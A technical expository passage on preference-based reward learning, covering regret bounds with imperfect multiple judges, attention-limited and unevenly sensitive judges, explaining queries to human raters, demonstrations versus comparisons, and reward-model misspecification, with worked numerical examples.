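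*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for learning over K episodes. In each episode, M sources, such as annotators or automated judges, compare the agent's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory differs slightly from an ideal judge's, and for each source these differences add up to at most ω over all episodes. Regret is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory to the reference policy's.

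In the worst case, the regret of any algorithm is at least on the order of

max(√(K/M), ω),

up to logarithms and never more than K. The first term is due to noise, and additional sources reduce it. The second is due to imperfection and doesn't depend on M. The paper also gives an algorithm whose regret has order √(K/M) + ω as K, M and ω vary.

For 10,000 episodes, going from one source to 25 reduces the first term from 100 to 20. But if each source is off by an average of one percentage point per comparison, ω is 100, so the regret can remain around 100 however many sources there are. With 25 sources, noise is the larger problem only if the average deviation is below 0.2 percentage points.

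Treating all answers as unbiased can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a standard optimistic algorithm that averages the sources has regret of order ω√K. Ignoring constants, this is 1,000 for K = 10,000 and ω = 10, whereas the bound for their own algorithm with 25 sources is about 30. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is very uncertain, so a few misleading answers to them can't dominate the fit.

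### When judges don't notice the difference

Judges may also miss something important because they have little time. Xing models the log-odds of preferring one option as

η + βx,

where x is the difference in reward that the judge would find after careful study, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a tendency unrelated to x, such as a liking for familiar formats. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, η is 0 and β is 1.

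A 50–50 split can therefore mean that two options are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few people notice. If η is 0 and β is known, finding out which option is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 3.24/(β²x²) answers. For x = 1, this is about 3 answers at full attention (β = 1) and 324 at a tenth of it (β = 0.1). If β is unknown, no number of answers alone can distinguish a small difference from a large one that most people overlook.

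Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, so the majority is right about every pair. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks B first, because B's large lead over C raises its score. Collecting more answers in the same proportions makes the wrong ranking more certain. Comparing A and B more often than the other pairs would correct it, which is another reason to concentrate questions on the leading candidates.

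Real votes show some of this inconsistency. In the Chatbot Arena data, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no single score per model can reproduce it. Random voting noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The practical effect was small, since using the best single score per model lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Uneven attention is only one possible cause, because the votes combine different people and prompts.

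Judges also differ in how sharply they discriminate. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgments in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The slope β, which measures sensitivity, differed by a factor of six between the least and most sensitive person. For close comparisons, the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/β², so one answer from the most sensitive judge can be worth up to 36 from the least sensitive. A pilot that includes questions with known answers could reveal such differences, and it is worth paying a judge with twice the slope up to four times as much per answer.

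Response times also help and are free to record. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times gave some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice gave almost none. Whether this works for long texts or robot trajectories is an open question.

### Telling judges what to look for

When a person's attention is limited, the agent can help direct it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that has learned from a person's demonstrations, where the person may have neglected some features, such as the distance between a mug of coffee and a human. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats the weights of the seemingly neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then requests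 the comparisons with the largest information gain, which mostly concern the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

In two simulated kitchen and office scenes, this starting point improved the result over standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after 5 questions and 11.3% after 10. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after 4 questions in one setting with two neglected features. None of these gains depended on explanations.

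In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but results declined as the number of questions grew. Simulated people who looked only at the coffee's distance from the human gave no information about how to weigh that distance against the other goals. Explanations should therefore become broader as the agent learns.

Twelve people also tried the system, answering 10 questions for each of two tasks. Both the better starting point and the explanations improved the learned reward, and each worked better when combined with the other. Participants found questions with explanations easier and less tiring but did not clearly prefer them overall. The researchers told the system which feature was neglected, so the study doesn't include the errors a robot would make in identifying that feature itself.

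### Demonstrations or comparisons

Asking for demonstrations can be better when the budget is very small. Larian and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible reward weights remained after 1 to 20 pieces of feedback in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget, because one demonstration shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative at each step, whereas a comparison rules out only the weights that favour the losing trajectory. After 15 to 20 queries, the region left by comparisons was nearly as small.

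With unlimited error-free answers, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations, because demonstrations reveal only which behaviour is best, while comparisons can also rank the bad options. Larian and colleagues prove this for environments in which such rankings add information, but their experiment did not reach the point where comparisons overtake demonstrations. The additional information helps when some options later become unavailable, but not when the agent only needs the best policy in the same environment.

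A query count doesn't show how much effort each answer takes. Merker and colleagues compared their participants, who answered comparisons, with an earlier group who had physically guided a robot arm. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the physical demand at 31.7 for guiding the arm and 3.8 for answering comparisons. They rated overall workload at 24.2 for guiding and 17.4 for comparisons, but with 12 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. A planner should measure how long both kinds of answer take and compare them per hour.

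### When the reward model leaves something out

Kong and Yang's guarantee, like most of the others, assumes that the true pattern of answers belongs to a known class of functions. If it doesn't, more labels lead to the best approximation within the class, which can still produce the wrong policy.

Suppose the food robot has one feature for each food but none for ripeness. Ripe corn is worth 1 to the person, unripe corn 0.4, and half of the corn is ripe. With enough ratings, the robot values all corn at 0.7, so it always takes the apple, worth 0.76. A robot that could recognize ripe corn would earn 0.88 on average. More ratings cannot close this gap of 0.12 per episode, because the robot has no feature for ripeness.

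Corn ratings can look scattered because the judge is unreliable or because the robot's model lacks a feature that affects them. Data from the pilot can show which is the cause. If two people rate the same ear of corn and agree, but the model often predicts their ratings badly even with plenty of data, the problem is the model. Sorting its largest errors by properties it doesn't use, such as colour or age, may then reveal the missing feature.

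Including every conceivable feature from the start requires many more labels. Going from 10 features to 15 multiplies the label count by 2.25 if it grows with d², where d is the number of features, and by 3.4 if it grows with d³. A planner can start with a small model and add features when its error levels off above what the judges' disagreement explains. The old labels remain useful as long as someone kept the rated items and not just the features computed from them.
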